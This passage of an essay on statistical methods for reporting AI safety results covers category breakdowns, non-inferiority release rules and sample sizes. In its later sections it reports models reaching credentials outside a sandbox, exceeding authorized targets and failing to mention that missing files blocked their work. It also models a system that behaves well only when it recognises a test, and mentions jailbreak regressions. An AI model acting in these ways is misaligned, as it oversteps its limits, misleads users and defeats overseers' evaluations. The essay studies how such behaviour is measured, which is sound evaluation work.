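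### Reporting results by category

Reporting safety results by category exposes regressions that an average hides. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that the models performed much like earlier ones on general safety tests and rarely refused harmless requests, but that their answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm got worse in some respects. Anthropic says changes to the standing instructions on its own site, claude.ai, largely dealt with the problem. Those changes wouldn't protect people who use the models through another company's product.

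OpenAI also reported mixed results for gpt-5-main, which did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests for help with violent and nonviolent crime but significantly worse on threatening hate speech. An overall safety score could have shown no change.

Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave safety results as changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The new model did 4.1% worse with text prompts and 9.6% worse with images, which Google attributed partly to false alarms by its graders. This format makes a regression easy to see, but it doesn't show how safe either version was. A rise of four percentage points would quintuple a harm rate of 1% but increase a rate of 40% by only a tenth.

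Dividing results into categories also produces more false alarms. If a developer tests 20 categories and nothing has changed, there is a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Someone could use this to dismiss a real regression as chance, so it is better to collect new answers in the flagged category and test it again.

### A release rule with a margin

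The formats so far describe results but don't include a rule for acting on them. Many developers follow an informal rule of releasing the new version unless it is significantly worse. In the opening example, harm rose by 0.10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.01 to 0.21. Because the interval includes zero, the increase isn't statistically significant and the new version passes.

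A non-inferiority test, which researchers often use to compare a new drug with an established one, puts the burden of proof on the new version. The developer chooses the largest acceptable increase in harm before the test, and releases the new version only if the data rule out anything worse. That limit is the non-inferiority margin, M. With n answers from each version, the rule is to release only if

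(p_new − p_old) + 1.645 × √[p_old(1 − p_old)/n + p_new(1 − p_new)/n] < M,

where p_old and p_new are the harm rates in the test. The left side is a 95% upper bound on the increase. In the example it comes to

0.10 + 1.645 × 0.055 ≈ 0.19 percentage points.

If the margin is 0.05 points, the new version fails.

The two rules also treat small tests differently. Under the informal rule, a developer who collects few answers is unlikely to find a significant problem, so a careless test makes a release easier. Under the non-inferiority rule, a careless test makes it harder. With 10,000 answers from each version, even a new version exactly as safe as the old one would pass only about 30% of the time. To give it an 80% chance, the developer needs

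n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p)/M²

answers from each version, where p is their shared harm rate. With p at 0.1%, this gives the following sample sizes.

| Margin, in percentage points | Highest harm rate the rule is meant to accept | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20% | 12,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.15% | 49,400 |
| 0.02 | 0.12% | 309,000 |

With the middle margin and 49,400 answers, a version that gives harmful answers twice as often as the old one would pass less than one time in a thousand.

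The choice of rule affects how companies describe their results. GPT-5's system card lists three categories, including sexual content involving minors, in which gpt-5-main did worse than GPT-4o, but not significantly. OpenAI says these differences can be attributed to noise. That may well be true, but the lack of significance doesn't prove it. A non-inferiority rule would require OpenAI to show that any decline in safety in these categories was smaller than a stated margin.

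Statistics can't determine what the margin should be. Even an increase of 0.05 percentage points in the rate of harmful answers would mean 1.25 million more of them a day across the 2.5 billion daily messages that ChatGPT reportedly receives. Each kind of harm needs its own margin, because one suited to mild rudeness would be far too large for lethal advice.

Small increases in harm can also add up across releases. If each of ten releases raises the harm rate by the full allowed margin of 0.05 percentage points, the rate goes from 0.1% to 0.6% without any release breaking the rule. To prevent this, the developer can compare every release with one fixed early version as well as with its predecessor, or set a maximum harm rate for all versions.

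Testing many candidates creates another loophole. A version whose harm has risen by exactly the margin should fail, but it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tests 20 such candidates, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should therefore test the chosen candidate again on new answers.

Applying the rule to many categories has the opposite problem, since it can reject a version that is equally safe. If such a version has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent categories, it has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. To avoid this, the developer would need far more answers or would have to reserve strict margins for the most serious harms.

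A complete rule might require the new version to win a helpfulness vote and to stay within its margins for both harm and false refusals, no matter how large the win.

### How companies compared their November 2026 models

OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in November 2026 and reported how often the new models misbehaved compared with earlier ones. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside it. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

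These figures show how serious the behavior was in Mythos 5 and how much it has declined, which a win rate wouldn't. They don't show that Mythos 5.2 is better behaved than Opus 5.5. Detecting a difference as small as 0.2 percentage points would take about 120,000 scenarios for each model.

OpenAI's record over several versions is less consistent. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 system card that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The company then built a test of what models do when a task is difficult or impossible. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its next major model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

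A failure rate of 0% needs an upper bound. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. OpenAI cautions in a later note to its system card that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

The next release, GPT-6.2, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its users and developers intend. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

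Pairwise votes could easily reward this kind of failure. A user comparing two reports on a finished task may prefer the one without an awkward note about a missing file, because they can't tell from that report that the note should be there. To count such omissions, OpenAI needed tasks where it already knew what had gone wrong.

OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak in some ways. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company as saying that it changed how both models respond to high-risk requests after seeing this regression. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the regression plainly, but argues that similar scores on alignment tests may hide a decline, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

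### When a better score doesn't mean a safer product

One reason to doubt the scores is that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. OpenAI saw more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. If it recognizes a share a of the tests and misbehaves at rate r in real use, the tests will show a rate of

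(1 − a) × r.

If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, an old version that recognizes half the tests and otherwise misbehaves 1% of the time will have a measured rate of 0.5%. A new version that recognizes 90% of them and otherwise misbehaves 2% of the time will have a measured rate of 0.2%. The test results would show a large improvement even though misbehavior outside recognized tests had doubled. Nobody knows how closely real models fit this description, but the risk is a good reason to count harm in real conversations as well. Votes from real users have an advantage here because the model is answering genuine requests.

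A score can also describe only one layer of protection. In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI says it combines the model's own refusals with separate filters and later checks for misuse. On a set of jailbreaks asking for help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whether the product became safer also depends on the other layers. Suppose filters had caught 99% of the harmful requests that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse, so that 0.41% of all harmful requests got through. If the company then relaxed the filters to catch only 90% of what GPT-6 Astra missed, 0.85% would get through. About twice as many harmful requests would succeed, even though the model refused far more often. These filter rates are invented, but a company may well be tempted to relax its filters when its model improves, because users dislike being blocked.

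SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a regression that outside testers found before the release. They switched off OpenAI's separate biology filters to test the model alone, and asked it for help with evading screening. Earlier models had refused such requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. Variants with the full production safeguards always refused, so the public would probably not have encountered this failure.

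The change was still worth finding, because a product with only one working layer has no protection if that layer fails. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request, and released the model on November 17. A small targeted test found a change that would almost certainly not have shown up in ordinary users' votes.

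### Where pairwise comparison still works best

Harm rates work only when people can agree on what counts as harm, and many differences that matter for safety are too subtle for such agreement. When a user writes about a parent's death, two answers may both be accurate, offer support and break no rule, yet one may be warm and the other faintly mechanical. Many people could say which answer they would rather receive, even though few could say whether it deserves a 7 or an 8 for compassion.

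The same is true of judgment. If someone asks whether to confront an alcoholic brother, one answer might give advice slightly too readily and another slightly too reluctantly. An experienced counselor could compare the two without a scale for either fault. Jeong and colleagues' automated judges also did better on ordinary pairs when they compared the answers side by side.

Comparisons can also distinguish models that both score near the top of an absolute scale. On the four groups of jailbreaks in GPT-5's system card, gpt-5-thinking and o3 both gave safe answers at least 98.5% of the time. The experts on violent attacks still preferred gpt-5-thinking's answers almost two to one, partly because of differences in detail that would not have changed a pass-or-fail grade.
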